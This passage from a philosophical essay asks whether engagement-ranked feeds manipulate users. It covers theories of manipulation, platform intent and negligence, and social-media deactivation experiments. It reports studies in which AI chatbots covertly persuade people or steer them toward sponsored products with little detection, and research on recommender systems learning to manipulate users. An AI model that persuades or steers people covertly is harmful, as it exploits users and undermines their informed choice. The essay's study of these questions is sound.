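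Streaks fit Rudinow's description fairly well. A streak count of 112 is worth nothing in itself, and people come back largely because they hate to lose something they have built up. Whether that counts as a weakness depends on the person, since some people enjoy streaks as a game and don't much mind losing one.

### Mistakes and clusters

In a theory published in 2025, Noggle argues that trickery and manipulative pressure both work by inducing a mistake. This explains what the two have in common, which simply defining manipulation as one or the other would not. Someone who falls for a trick ends up with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The father makes this second mistake if he buys the phone while still thinking it a waste of money.

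But he might instead decide that a quiet house is worth giving in for. He would not then be acting against his judgement, yet his son still seems to have manipulated him. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure really works through akrasia, and cases like this support Cohen's doubt.

The mistake account is still the most useful of these definitions for judging a platform, because it separates temptation from manipulation by how the influence works. A bakery window would sell bread even if nobody ever acted against their better judgement, since plenty of people want bread. Autoplay is similar if it mostly saves people from tapping for a video they would have chosen anyway. But if most of the extra viewing comes from people who think they should stop as they watch, autoplay works by inducing mistakes. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set time limits for themselves,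 which suggests that some use is of this kind, but the experiment measured whole apps rather than particular features.

Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will work. In a 2025 book, he argues that it is a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees but share no fixed set of features. Typical features include an intention to operate the person like a mechanism, getting into her head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, effects she does not want, and behaviour that people would not expect in the situation. Iago's conduct has nearly all of these features, and the nagging teenager's has a few. There is no sharp boundary between clear manipulation and clearly innocent influence.

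Cohen's account fits the variety of cases better than any of the definitions, but it is broad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. A platform's defender could therefore accept that a feed is manipulative in this sense without conceding that anything is wrong with it, so a critic who relies on Cohen has to say which of the features make the feed objectionable.

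### What each account implies

The table applies the six accounts to an adult who knows in general terms that the app wants her to stay.

| Account | Ranking by predicted viewing time | Autoplay | Infinite scroll | Streak | Hard-to-find cancel button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | Unclear: she knows the feed is personalised but not why this video appeared | No: she sees the next video start | Borderline: a missing end is easy to overlook but also easy to discover | No: the counter's purpose is obvious | Sometimes: yes if she concludes that she cannot cancel, no if she sees through the design |
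| Interference with reasons | Depends on whether her reasons include enjoyment at the time | Probably: it removes a pause in which she might have decided to stop | Probably: it removes a natural place to stop | Often: she returns for the number and not for the videos | Yes: her reasons for leaving are the same, but acting on them is harder |
| Trickery | Sometimes: yes if it holds her attention on what matters little to her | Usually no: it gives her no false belief or unsuitable emotion | Usually no, for the same reason | Probably: it makes a trivial loss feel serious | Yes if the layout misleads her about whether or how she can cancel |
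| Pressure | No: leaving costs her nothing but the next video | No: one tap stops it | No: she can stop at any point | Yes, weakly: missing a day costs her the count | Yes: leaving costs time and patience |
| Mistake | Depends on whether it works by keeping her there against her judgement | Yes for viewers it keeps in that way, no for those it saves a tap | As for autoplay | Yes if she returns to avoid a loss that she considers trivial | Yes: she goes on paying for something she has decided to give up |
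| Cluster | Middling: opaque and personal, but expected | Fairly weak: it exploits inertia in plain view | Slightly stronger: it exploits inertia and is harder to notice | Middling: it exploits dislike of loss, but openly | Strong: it is opaque, unwanted and unexpected after such an easy sign-up |

The cancel button is the easy case because the woman has already decided to leave. Nobody has to guess at her considered preference or choose between her planning self and her acting self. The obstacles also offer her no benefit. If the company moved the button to the front page, the main difference would be that people who wanted to leave could do so. A single confirmation screen is different, because it protects people who tapped by accident.

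Although the company has hidden the button, the covert account handles this case less well than the others do, because many people who hunt for the button understand exactly why it is hard to find. They give up because they are tired. Someone might also say that the company has obstructed the woman without manipulating her. Claudia Mills, for instance, reserves the word "manipulation" for certain ways of changing how a person sees her choice, as opposed to changing the choice itself. A regulator can object to the obstacles without deciding what to call them.

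Ranking is the hard case because the same operation can help a user or work against her. The same formula might show the woman a video at noon that she is glad to have seen and one at midnight that keeps her awake. Ranking also can't be compared with an unranked feed, because every feed has to put something first. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any options, similarly argue that a cafeteria does no wrong by choosing what to put at eye level, since something must go there.

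The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a man on a crowded underground train, on his way to a job interview. He cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a company that has to put some video first is still responsible for its reasons for choosing one. But the story does not settle whether choosing by predicted viewing time is more like pushing a rival off a train or like choosing songs for a party by how long they keep people dancing.

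Ranking that deliberately targeted a weakness would be much easier to judge. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect from teenagers' activity on the site when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements at them. If a company deliberately showed lonely adults whatever kept lonely people online longest, most of the accounts would count it as manipulation, because the company would have picked out a weakness and used it. A system that ranks by viewing time could select the same videos without anyone at the company knowing that loneliness was involved.

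Barnhill suggests a way around the dispute about definitions. As summarised in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), she advises asking what concern people are expressing when they call an online influence manipulative, and then whether that kind of influence is a problem. For ranking, the concern might be that the company conceals how it selects videos, keeps people watching after they want to stop, or takes advantage of distress. Someone could prove one of these complaints about a particular feed and find no evidence for the others.

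### Which fact does the company have to hide?

Secrecy is the most common of these complaints. Users generally know that platforms personalise their feeds, but hardly anyone could say why a particular video appeared. Whether a feed is covert therefore depends on whether the company has to be hiding the personalisation itself or the reasons it shows each video.

If manipulation requires that something be hidden from users, it cannot be the fact of personalisation, or feeds would manipulate only newcomers. It is unlikely to be the company's motive either, since most adults can guess that an app wants them to stay. Motive matters more if the company lies about it. Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator always presents intentions that differ from his real ones. A company would fit that description if it promised to show people only what was good for them and then ranked content by viewing time,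 but not if it had promised nothing.

Hiding the reason for showing each item is not enough to make a company's influence manipulation. If it were, a radio producer would manipulate her listeners with every song, and friends would manipulate each other whenever they recommended a film without explaining why. Disclosing the full reason might not help users either. X's software makes about sixty predictions for each post, and few people would choose what to read more wisely if they saw them all.

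Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires the target to be unaware of the manipulator's strategy while he is using it. For the woman, the relevant fact might be that the app has learned she watches arguments late at night and is showing her one now because she will probably stay for it. That is more specific than "the feed is personalised" and far simpler than the full ranking calculation. She could take it into account when deciding whether to watch, but the app gives her no easy way to discover it. So the covert account can plausibly apply to ranking, but only if such a fact exists and the company means to exploit it.

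In 2005, Alan Strudler described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person does not know about it. On this definition, telling the person about the chain should be enough to stop it from working.

Klenk describes two people who understand how they are being influenced but are affected anyway. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter promotes posts that stir up emotion, and she knows that some of the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away angrier at the media and the Left. Klenk thinks both have been manipulated, and that it is especially troubling when an influence works on people who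 understand it.

Neither example is decisive. Zaire may simply have started thinking about a question that many people reconsider at thirty. In Marianne's case, the people who write the posts are the obvious manipulators, and Klenk leaves open whether the algorithm is one too. A defender of the covert account could say that Marianne gives in to a temptation she understands, as a dieter does outside a bakery.

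Klenk has a stronger objection, which does not depend on examples. On the covert account, if a car buyer realises that a salesman is playing on his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him. Whether he was manipulated then depends on how alert he was, when it should depend mainly on what the salesman did. Klenk worries that this encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues can partly answer that the salesman still tried to manipulate the buyer, and that we can blame people for trying. But their account does imply that the same feed could manipulate one viewer and only tempt another who is better informed.

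Experiments with chatbots give some idea of which disclosures change people's behaviour. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), each participant discussed one of sixty British policy proposals with a persuasive chatbot. Telling participants that they were talking to an AI made little difference to how much it persuaded them. Telling them that it was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive on all sixty issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different issues towards one another, so the effect is less uniform than these figures suggest. The researchers had also picked issues on which AI had proved persuasive before. Still, the result suggests that disclosing a chatbot's purpose can matter more than disclosing that it is an AI.

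*Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, found that a warning did not detectably weaken a chatbot's influence when it argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by 9.1 points even when the researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. This may be because most of the chatbot's influence seems to have come from evidence, which is just as good when the listener knows why someone is presenting it. In another condition of the same experiment, where the chatbot could not use facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

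An influence can therefore still work after it is disclosed, for opposite reasons. The conspiracy theorists changed their minds because they had heard good arguments, while Wilson relapsed because she had a craving that Adams knew how to provoke. If viewers kept watching after an app explained its ranking, that would count against the charge of covert influence, but it would not show whether the videos were worth watching or merely hard to resist.

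### Is hidden influence strong influence?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the common assumption that an influence people cannot see must be powerful. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

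Eight weeks of covert influence moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The groups differed in more than secrecy. The stealthy chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, which probably doesn't happen often in most people's chats, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. Open persuasion also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore good evidence that hidden persuasion can be very weak, but not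 that secrecy made it weak.

Hidden influence can be much stronger when people have no settled view to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would have produced a sponsored pick about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero for detection.

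| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

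The chatbot was about a third less successful when it hid its persuasion, presumably because it had to give up its most forceful tactics. But it still steered far more people than placement did, and very few of them noticed. Choosing the next video is more like choosing a free book than changing one's mind about economic policy, so this experiment is more useful to critics of feeds than the one on politics.

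The two placement conditions resemble ranking most closely, and they had the weakest effects, which a libertarian could cite as evidence that order alone has little power over people. But the sponsored books were random, whereas a feed puts first whatever it predicts a particular user will respond to. The shoppers were also looking for something and could compare several books, while a video app plays one video at a time to someone who may not be looking for anything. The experiment in which an algorithmic timeline led people to load about 709 more tweets is better evidence of how ranking affects how much people use a platform.

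Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices once they knew about the steering. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and 30% to 39% in each condition kept the book. The researchers then explained the experiment and offered the choice again. In the three conditions with active persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one keeper in seven. This is close to the test Crisp proposed for advertising, and most of the keepers passed it. But the fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels all along, so some of them may have been reacting to the explanation itself rather than to anything they had just learned.

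These chatbot experiments can correct the assumption that an influence is powerful because nobody notices it, but they do not measure how strongly a feed influences its users. Velez and colleagues measured opinions on one policy, not hours of viewing, and their chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas a feed mostly offers people more of what they have already responded to. Velez and colleagues also point out that a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. A feed has more control here because it chooses the subject every time. It also presents many items a day, sometimes for years, and adjusts them to each user's reactions.

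Even a very weak influence can be manipulation on the covert account, which defines manipulation by how someone influences a person, not how much. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If they are right, a critic who has shown that a feed manipulates people still needs evidence that it has made them less able to govern themselves.

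A platform could collect some of that evidence about feeds by adding a line to each video for a random half of its users, such as "We chose this because you tend to keep watching videos like it at this hour". If those users watched much less, concealment would explain a good part of why they had watched so much, and the covert account would fit. If they watched as much as before and regretted it as often, critics would do better to rely on Noggle's idea of a mistake. If they watched as much and were content, it would be hard to say that the feed had done more than find videos they liked.

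## Decide whether manipulation requires an intention

Suppose the woman's video app ranks videos only by predicted viewing time. Its ranking system has learned that people who open the app late at night, scroll slowly and never comment watch longest when shown stories about people whose friends have deserted them. Most of these users are lonely, and the stories deepen the mood that keeps them watching, often after they think they should stop. This month the woman is one of them. No engineer chose this pattern, and nobody at the company knows about it. The system has no concept of loneliness and uses only statistics about scrolling speeds and times of day.

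If a man kept her on the phone every night by telling her such stories because he knew she was lonely, we would say he was manipulating her. The app affects her in the same way, but nobody meant it to.

Ordinary engineering can produce patterns like this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems. If they keep the versions that earn the most, they may end up selecting a strategy that works on people over months, even though they trained each version only on short-term results.

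### Who could have the intention?

A good reason to include intention in the definition of manipulation is that a definition based only on the quality of someone's decision would include innocent acts. Joris Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, gives an example in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025). Alice has spent the evening looking at photographs of her friends at parties and feels insecure about staying at home. Brandon, who doesn't know this, texts to invite her to a concert, and in her anxious state she says yes. She may have decided badly, but Brandon did not manipulate her.

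If manipulation requires an intention, somebody or something must have intended to exploit the woman's loneliness. The candidates are the company, an employee and the algorithm, and Graff objects to all three.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything. Graff notes that most theorists of group intentions trace them back to the intentions of individuals. One could instead attribute an intention to a company whenever doing so best explains its decisions and public statements. Graff objects that companies control their statements carefully and that these are often too vague to reveal an intention. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen argued that Google has a manipulative state of mind, citing its advice to "consider multiple monetization models for your app". Graff replies that this advice isn't about how anyone should influence users. However, his objection to relying on statements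 concerns only the evidence, and a company's internal records could provide evidence that is missing from its press releases.

Employees have intentions, but perhaps none of them intends the effect. One team builds the model that predicts viewing time, another decides how often to retrain it, and a manager approves the release because viewing has gone up. A group can be able to foresee a harm that no single member could reasonably have foreseen, and a person who could not foresee a result did not intend it.

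Even an admission of intent by a platform's creators may prove little. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said in 2017 that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". Michael Klenk argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) that such an intention is only tenuously connected to the influence on any one user. The longer quotation in Klenk's *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* also shows that Parker was describing the small rewards people get from likes and comments, so his remark is poor evidence about why a ranking system picks a particular video.

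The third candidate is the algorithm. Graff thinks critics of platforms should not rest their case on algorithms having intentions, because that idea is too controversial. Carroll and colleagues use "intention" in a sense that does not imply a mind. For them, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. The app's system might intend longer viewing in this sense, since it compares videos by expected viewing time and picks the one with the longest. But it cannot plan to exploit loneliness, because it has no representation of loneliness.

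If manipulation requires an intention to exploit, the app probably did not manipulate the woman. A defender of the requirement can accept this conclusion, because an influence can be wrong without being manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron proposes a weaker requirement, that a manipulator need only intend some result and be reckless about how to bring it about. The company intended longer viewing. Whether it was reckless depends on what it knew, or chose not to find out, about how its system achieved this.

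### Accounts that do without an intention

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue that manipulation does not require an intention. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they write that a behaviour is manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and only if this tendency is part of the reason the behaviour occurs.

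They test the second condition on Daniel, who is three months sober. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. Her face has bypassed his reasoning, but that effect does not explain why she looks the way she does, so she has not manipulated him. Brandon has not manipulated Alice for the same reason, since he would have sent his text whatever mood she was in.

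The app's case depends on which effect explains the ranking. The system shows the desertion stories because they increase viewing, but it would promote a good documentary for that reason too. Suppose the stories hold lonely users for 12 minutes, 8 of them after those users have concluded that they should stop, while a comedy would hold them for 6 minutes that they are happy to spend. The system puts the stories first. If people always stopped when they thought they should, the stories would hold them for only 4 minutes and the comedy would come first. The stories therefore owe their place to the viewing that people did against their own judgement, and the app passes the test for manipulation. (The numbers are invented.)

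Graff objects that usually nobody can explain why a complex learning system produced a particular output, and that we should not excuse a company because its system is obscure. This is a serious practical problem, but the comparison above requires measuring when people want to stop, not tracing a calculation through the system. A company could measure this by asking a sample of users.

Klenk looks instead at how the influencer chooses a method. In an early version of his view, which he now calls the indifference view, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do something by a certain method and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing it. In place of an aim, Klenk now requires only that the influence have the function of affecting people, which a design can have even if nobody intended it.

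On this view, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes is manipulative, since she would have lied if lying had worked better. By the same standard, the video app is manipulative because it selects videos only for viewing time. Klenk argues that aiming to maximise engagement crowds out the aim of revealing reasons.

But the indifference view is broad. By Klenk's own account, it includes ordinary advertising, putting healthy food where schoolchildren will notice it, and promising a child chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. The last example is odd, because the promise gives the boy a good reason to go to bed. The view would also count an engagement-ranked feed as manipulative when it shows the woman how to mend her dripping tap, since the system chose that video, too, for how long she was expected to watch. Klenk treated "manipulation" as a morally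 neutral word in the early paper, and in 2024 he acknowledged that avoiding an overly broad category remains a key challenge. Indifference is a reason to examine a feed's effects on people, but it does not establish any wrongdoing.

Sven Nyholm takes a middle position in the collection that Jongepier and Klenk edited. He doubts that any present technology is the kind of moral agent that can have the vice of manipulativeness. But technology can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way, just as a robot can make a sad face without feeling sad. The video app plays on a need, as human manipulators sometimes do, so its influence is manipulation-like. This describes the case accurately but leaves open whether manipulation-like influence is as objectionable as manipulation itself.

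Nyholm also suggests, more usefully, that technologies can belong to human-machine teams that manipulate people. The people in the team design, monitor and update the system, and decide whether to keep using it. Even if none of them planned the loneliness pattern, they can become responsible for it by leaving it in place once they know about it.

We can also ignore the influencer and ask only what happened to the woman. The simplest version of this view judges by the outcome, but it would make Daniel's stranger a manipulator. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* offers a better version, in which a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's jealousy would be just as much the product of mistreatment. The words "in the right way" exclude cases such as that of a hostage who comes to love playing a piano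 she finds in her kidnappers' cellar. The kidnapping led to her passion, but she could have acquired it in similar circumstances without any injustice.

To apply this to the woman, we would have to know whether the app treated her unjustly. Critics usually call the feed manipulative to show that it wronged her, so they cannot assume that it wronged her when arguing that it was manipulative. A follower of Nozick would deny that the company had violated any of her rights, and the two sides would still disagree about whether the app wronged her.

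The explanatory test gives the most plausible results of these accounts. Under it, the desertion stories count as manipulation, but Brandon's case, the stranger's and the tap video do not. It also lets us call an influence manipulation without deciding who is to blame. Pepp and her co-authors regard the algorithm as the manipulator but place the duty of precaution on the company that releases it, much as we hold an owner responsible when her dog bites someone. Manipulation therefore does not require an intention. Critics who use the word in this sense should say so, because most people will hear it as an accusation of bad faith.

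### Graff's alternative

Graff thinks we can judge platforms without settling what counts as manipulation. On his autonomy risk view, an online influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs that wrong. He compares this with negligence. If a housing company's carelessness makes a building collapse on its tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. We can also blame whoever exposed people to asbestos without waiting to see which of them develop cancer.

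He takes autonomy to require that a person can act for good reasons and that her decisions fit reasonably well with her commitments and plans. A feed can interfere with either for an evening, or weaken the underlying ability over years. Fake news gives people bad reasons that look like good ones, and heavy use might weaken the attention and memory they need to judge reasons. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French, but advertisements that reach her whenever she feels insecure keep tempting her to go out. Going out once hardly affects her autonomy, but a year of such evenings might. If constant comparison with her friends also lowers her self-esteem, she may find it harder to keep to any plan.

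Graff gives two reasons for thinking that feeds create more of this risk than friends do. Feeds can detect passing moods from scrolling and cursor movements that a friend would never see, and they exploit any mood that raises their score. A friend who vividly describes a famine to get a donation is at least trying to direct attention to something he thinks is important. Graff offers his examples as illustrations, not as proof that the harms occur, and he calls the findings on self-esteem somewhat inconclusive.

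On this view, the company may have wronged the woman even though nobody knew about the loneliness pattern. It did wrong her if it could have predicted that a system rewarded only for viewing time would find some weakness and use it.

Nys and Engelen object that views of this kind assume people would have acted autonomously without the influence, when moods and accidents distort decisions all the time. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so a feed is at fault only if it makes people substantially less autonomous. His argument therefore depends on the factual claim that people are generally better able to govern themselves away from algorithmic feeds than on them. Allcott and colleagues' experiment gives that claim some support because it found self-control problems, although the average harm was small.

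### Does it condemn ordinary entertainment?

Taken literally, Graff's two conditions apply to far too much. A crime novelist who ends each chapter on a cliffhanger can predict that some readers will stay up later than they think they should, and she could refrain. The same is true of a broadcaster who shows a cup final on a work night. Graff narrows the conditions by requiring a high probability of a substantial loss of autonomy, and by pointing out that feeds target the weaknesses of individuals. The first limit excludes the novelist. The second explains why a feed deserves more suspicion than a novel, but it would not exclude a feed's harmless uses of personal data.

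The comparison with asbestos also overlooks benefit and consent. The people exposed had not agreed to the danger, and a safer material could have given them everything the asbestos did. Viewers enjoy much of what they watch and may accept some risk of watching too much. A mountain guide exposes clients to a risk of death, but he is not negligent if they understand the risk and he takes proper care.

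We ordinarily judge negligence by how likely and how serious the harm is, and how much we would have to give up to prevent it. Graff's view becomes more plausible if "could refrain" means that the company could have reduced the risk without taking away much of what users value. The novelist cannot remove the suspense without spoiling the book, but a video app could stop favouring desertion stories late at night, and most of the people who lost them would hardly notice. On this reading, a company is to blame for the avoidable features of its feed, but not for the feed being absorbing.

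### What outsiders can measure

The explanatory test requires evidence of why the system behaves as it does, while Graff's view requires evidence that the risk was predictable. Carroll and colleagues, who examine what researchers would have to measure, find that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on four concepts. They do not insist on any one combination.

| Concept | What it means | How to measure it | Main obstacle |
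|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | Draw a diagram of causes and check whether any route from the system's action to its reward runs through a change in the user | The written objective is not enough, because the training data matter too, and a system may never act on an incentive |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning the influence | Change its circumstances and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | There is no agreed measure, and most proposals need access to the system's internal workings |
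| Covertness | People do not know how the system is trying to change them | Ask them, or test how well they understand the system | People may be wrong about how it works, and asking about an influence encourages them to report one |
| Harm | People would have been better off without the influence | Compare them with how they would have changed otherwise | Researchers must decide what "otherwise" means and which changes are bad |

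The last obstacle is hard to overcome because a researcher's verdict could change depending on whether they compared the app with random videos, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all. If the app also shifted people's politics, the researcher could not tell by measuring the shift whether it was a harm.

Dropping intent also risks counting accidents as manipulation. Recommender systems sometimes show unusual items to test how people respond. One of these trials might happen to be covert, harmful and of a kind that training rewards, but it would be strange to call a single accident manipulation. Carroll and colleagues want a notion of intent partly to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. The explanatory test serves the same purpose, since an accidental trial does not occur because of its effect.

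Most platforms keep their systems secret, and a company has little reason to let researchers look for something that would embarrass it. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm in 2023, it left out the learned values inside its models, which auditors of manipulation would have needed most. A published ranking formula reveals much of the incentive, but not whether a prediction model has learned to recognise lonely people. Personalisation also makes auditing harder, because a company may produce so many different feeds that even its own staff cannot monitor them all or recover them later.

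### Evidence of a company's state of mind

A company's own records are therefore the best evidence of what it intended, ignored or should have known. They include the objectives it set, the tests it ran and what it did about the harms it found.

Suppose an analyst at the video app discovers the loneliness pattern while investigating a rise in late-night viewing. Her managers read the report and keep the pattern because it increases viewing. The influence was unintended before their decision, but now the company is exploiting lonely people on purpose. An email recording the managers' reason would be strong evidence of intent. So would an instruction to build a feature aimed at users who struggle to stop, or a test that counted those users' failure to stop as a success.

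An advertising business model would be much weaker evidence of manipulation. Klenk reasonably treats it as a sign that companies such as Facebook and Google aim to maximise engagement, but a company can pursue engagement without manipulating anyone, for example by making better videos.

Evidence of indifference consists largely of gaps in a company's records. The company measures minutes and return visits, but either never asks people whether they were glad they watched or never bases a decision on their answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its recommender consider the answer. A company that did this at some cost to its revenue would have a good defence against the charge of indifference.

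Penalties in the ranking formula are evidence too. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula that subtracts up to 10 points from a post that is probably clickbait, the same number that a predicted share can add. Real platforms have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts, which Carroll and colleagues take as some evidence that recommenders had learned to exploit such material. It also shows that these companies were not wholly indifferent and could correct a pattern once they had identified it. A company that penalised clickbait within weeks but did nothing for two years about a known harm to lonely users would have to explain the difference.

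A company can care about its users and still be negligent. To show negligence, a critic needs evidence that the company had warnings and failed to take a precaution it could easily have afforded. Those warnings could include complaints, published research, similar trouble at a competitor, or a sharp rise in viewing among people who say they want to watch less.

Judging companies only by what they knew would give them a reason not to investigate possible harms. If the analyst had never investigated the late-night viewing, there would be no report or email, but the woman would still be watching the same stories. Graff's standard avoids this problem because it covers risks a company should have known about. But almost any harm looks predictable afterwards, so a fair judge would have to ask what a careful company could have found out at the time, using the tests platforms already run to see whether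 a change increases viewing.

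## Separate harm to the user from harm to others

The harm principle protects adults only against interference for their own good. A man who plays the drums at three in the morning may be well informed and happy with his choice, but his neighbours can still stop him. Similarly, if using a feed harms other people, the law may restrict it even if every user chose it freely and without being manipulated. Critics can therefore argue that a feed harms others even if they have failed to show that its use is involuntary or that it is manipulative.

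The distinction also weakens the critics' case. However much sleep the woman with the video app loses, she harms only herself, but if she drives a bus the next morning, she puts her passengers at risk. Mill thought the law should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but should punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. By the same reasoning, the law could punish the woman for driving while exhausted without limiting how much video anyone watches.

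### Paying adults to leave

Researchers can test whether a platform harms its users by paying some of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. Some 61% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of this group $102 to leave and compared them with the rest, who stayed. More than 90% of those who took the money kept to the agreement.

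Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. The researchers estimated that this was 25% to 40% of the benefit of psychological treatments such as therapy. About 80% of the people who left said the break had been good for them. However, they followed the news less and knew less about recent events.

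Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27% for staying off it for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for only the first week, so both groups knew they were in a study about leaving.

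Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 52nd. The Instagram result may be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

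These benefits are small, partly because people switched to other apps. In the 2020 experiment, other apps took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram. The experiment therefore mostly compares using these two platforms with using other apps, and a break from every feed might have a larger effect. The effects may also be larger than average for some groups. Exploratory analysis suggests that people over 35 account for the Facebook result and women under 25 for the Instagram one.

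Both experiments excluded anyone who asked for too much money to leave, so they could not show how leaving affects the people who value the platforms most. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took part in the 2020 study, but the independent academics made the final decisions about the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

### Why would anyone charge $100 for a better month?

After the researchers in the 2018 experiment weighted their sample to resemble American Facebook users, the median person wanted $100 to leave for four weeks, and the mean was $180. Spending a month away lowered the price people named for a second month by at most 14%. They still wanted a large payment to leave again, even though the first month had left them slightly happier.

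People can feel slightly better after leaving Facebook and still demand a high price to stay off it if they want more from it than a good mood. Suppose a man's sister lives abroad and posts pictures of her children only on Facebook. The site makes him a little anxious, but he would not give up the pictures for less than $100. Sunstein (2026) suggests this kind of explanation in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, along with less flattering ones. People may have remembered their first price and merely adjusted it, or the improvement may have been so small that they did not notice it or connect it with leaving Facebook.

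The prices themselves are unreliable. Sunstein asked a representative sample of Americans what they would pay to use Facebook for a month, and the median current user offered $5. Among users asked how much they would need to be paid to give it up, the median answer was $99. People often demand about twice as much to part with something as they would pay to get it, but here they demanded about twenty times as much. Sunstein suspects that some people named a low figure in protest at being asked to pay for something that had always been free.

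Libertarians can argue that mood is only one of the things people care about, and that those who had tried a month without Facebook knew what they were giving up. Critics can reply that their asking prices partly reflect habit, and that most people who left were glad they had. The 2018 study concludes that asking prices overstate Facebook's benefits, but that the benefits would still be enormous after correcting for this.

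This dispute is about harm to users, so neither side's view can justify a restriction under the harm principle. But the asking price may have another explanation that involves other people, because each participant named a price for leaving while everyone else stayed.

### The collective trap

Suppose the woman belongs to a running club with twenty members. They used to talk after their runs, but now they joke and make plans on an app. The table uses invented figures to show what a month is worth to her in each situation, compared with a month in which no member uses the app.

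| | The other members use the app | No other member uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$20 | +$10 |
| She stays off it | −$70 | $0 |

Suppose a woman belongs to a group of twenty. If the other members use an app, she is $50 better off joining them, because she hates being left out more than she dislikes the app. But she is still $20 worse off than if no member used it. If an economist asked how much she would need to be paid to leave, she would say $50, and the economist might wrongly conclude that the app benefits her by that amount. If all twenty feel as she does, they will all join, even if none of them is addicted or mistaken, and each would pay up to $20 for everyone to stop.

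The price she would ask to leave alone is the value to her of the app's existence minus the value of being left out:

−20 − (−70) = 50

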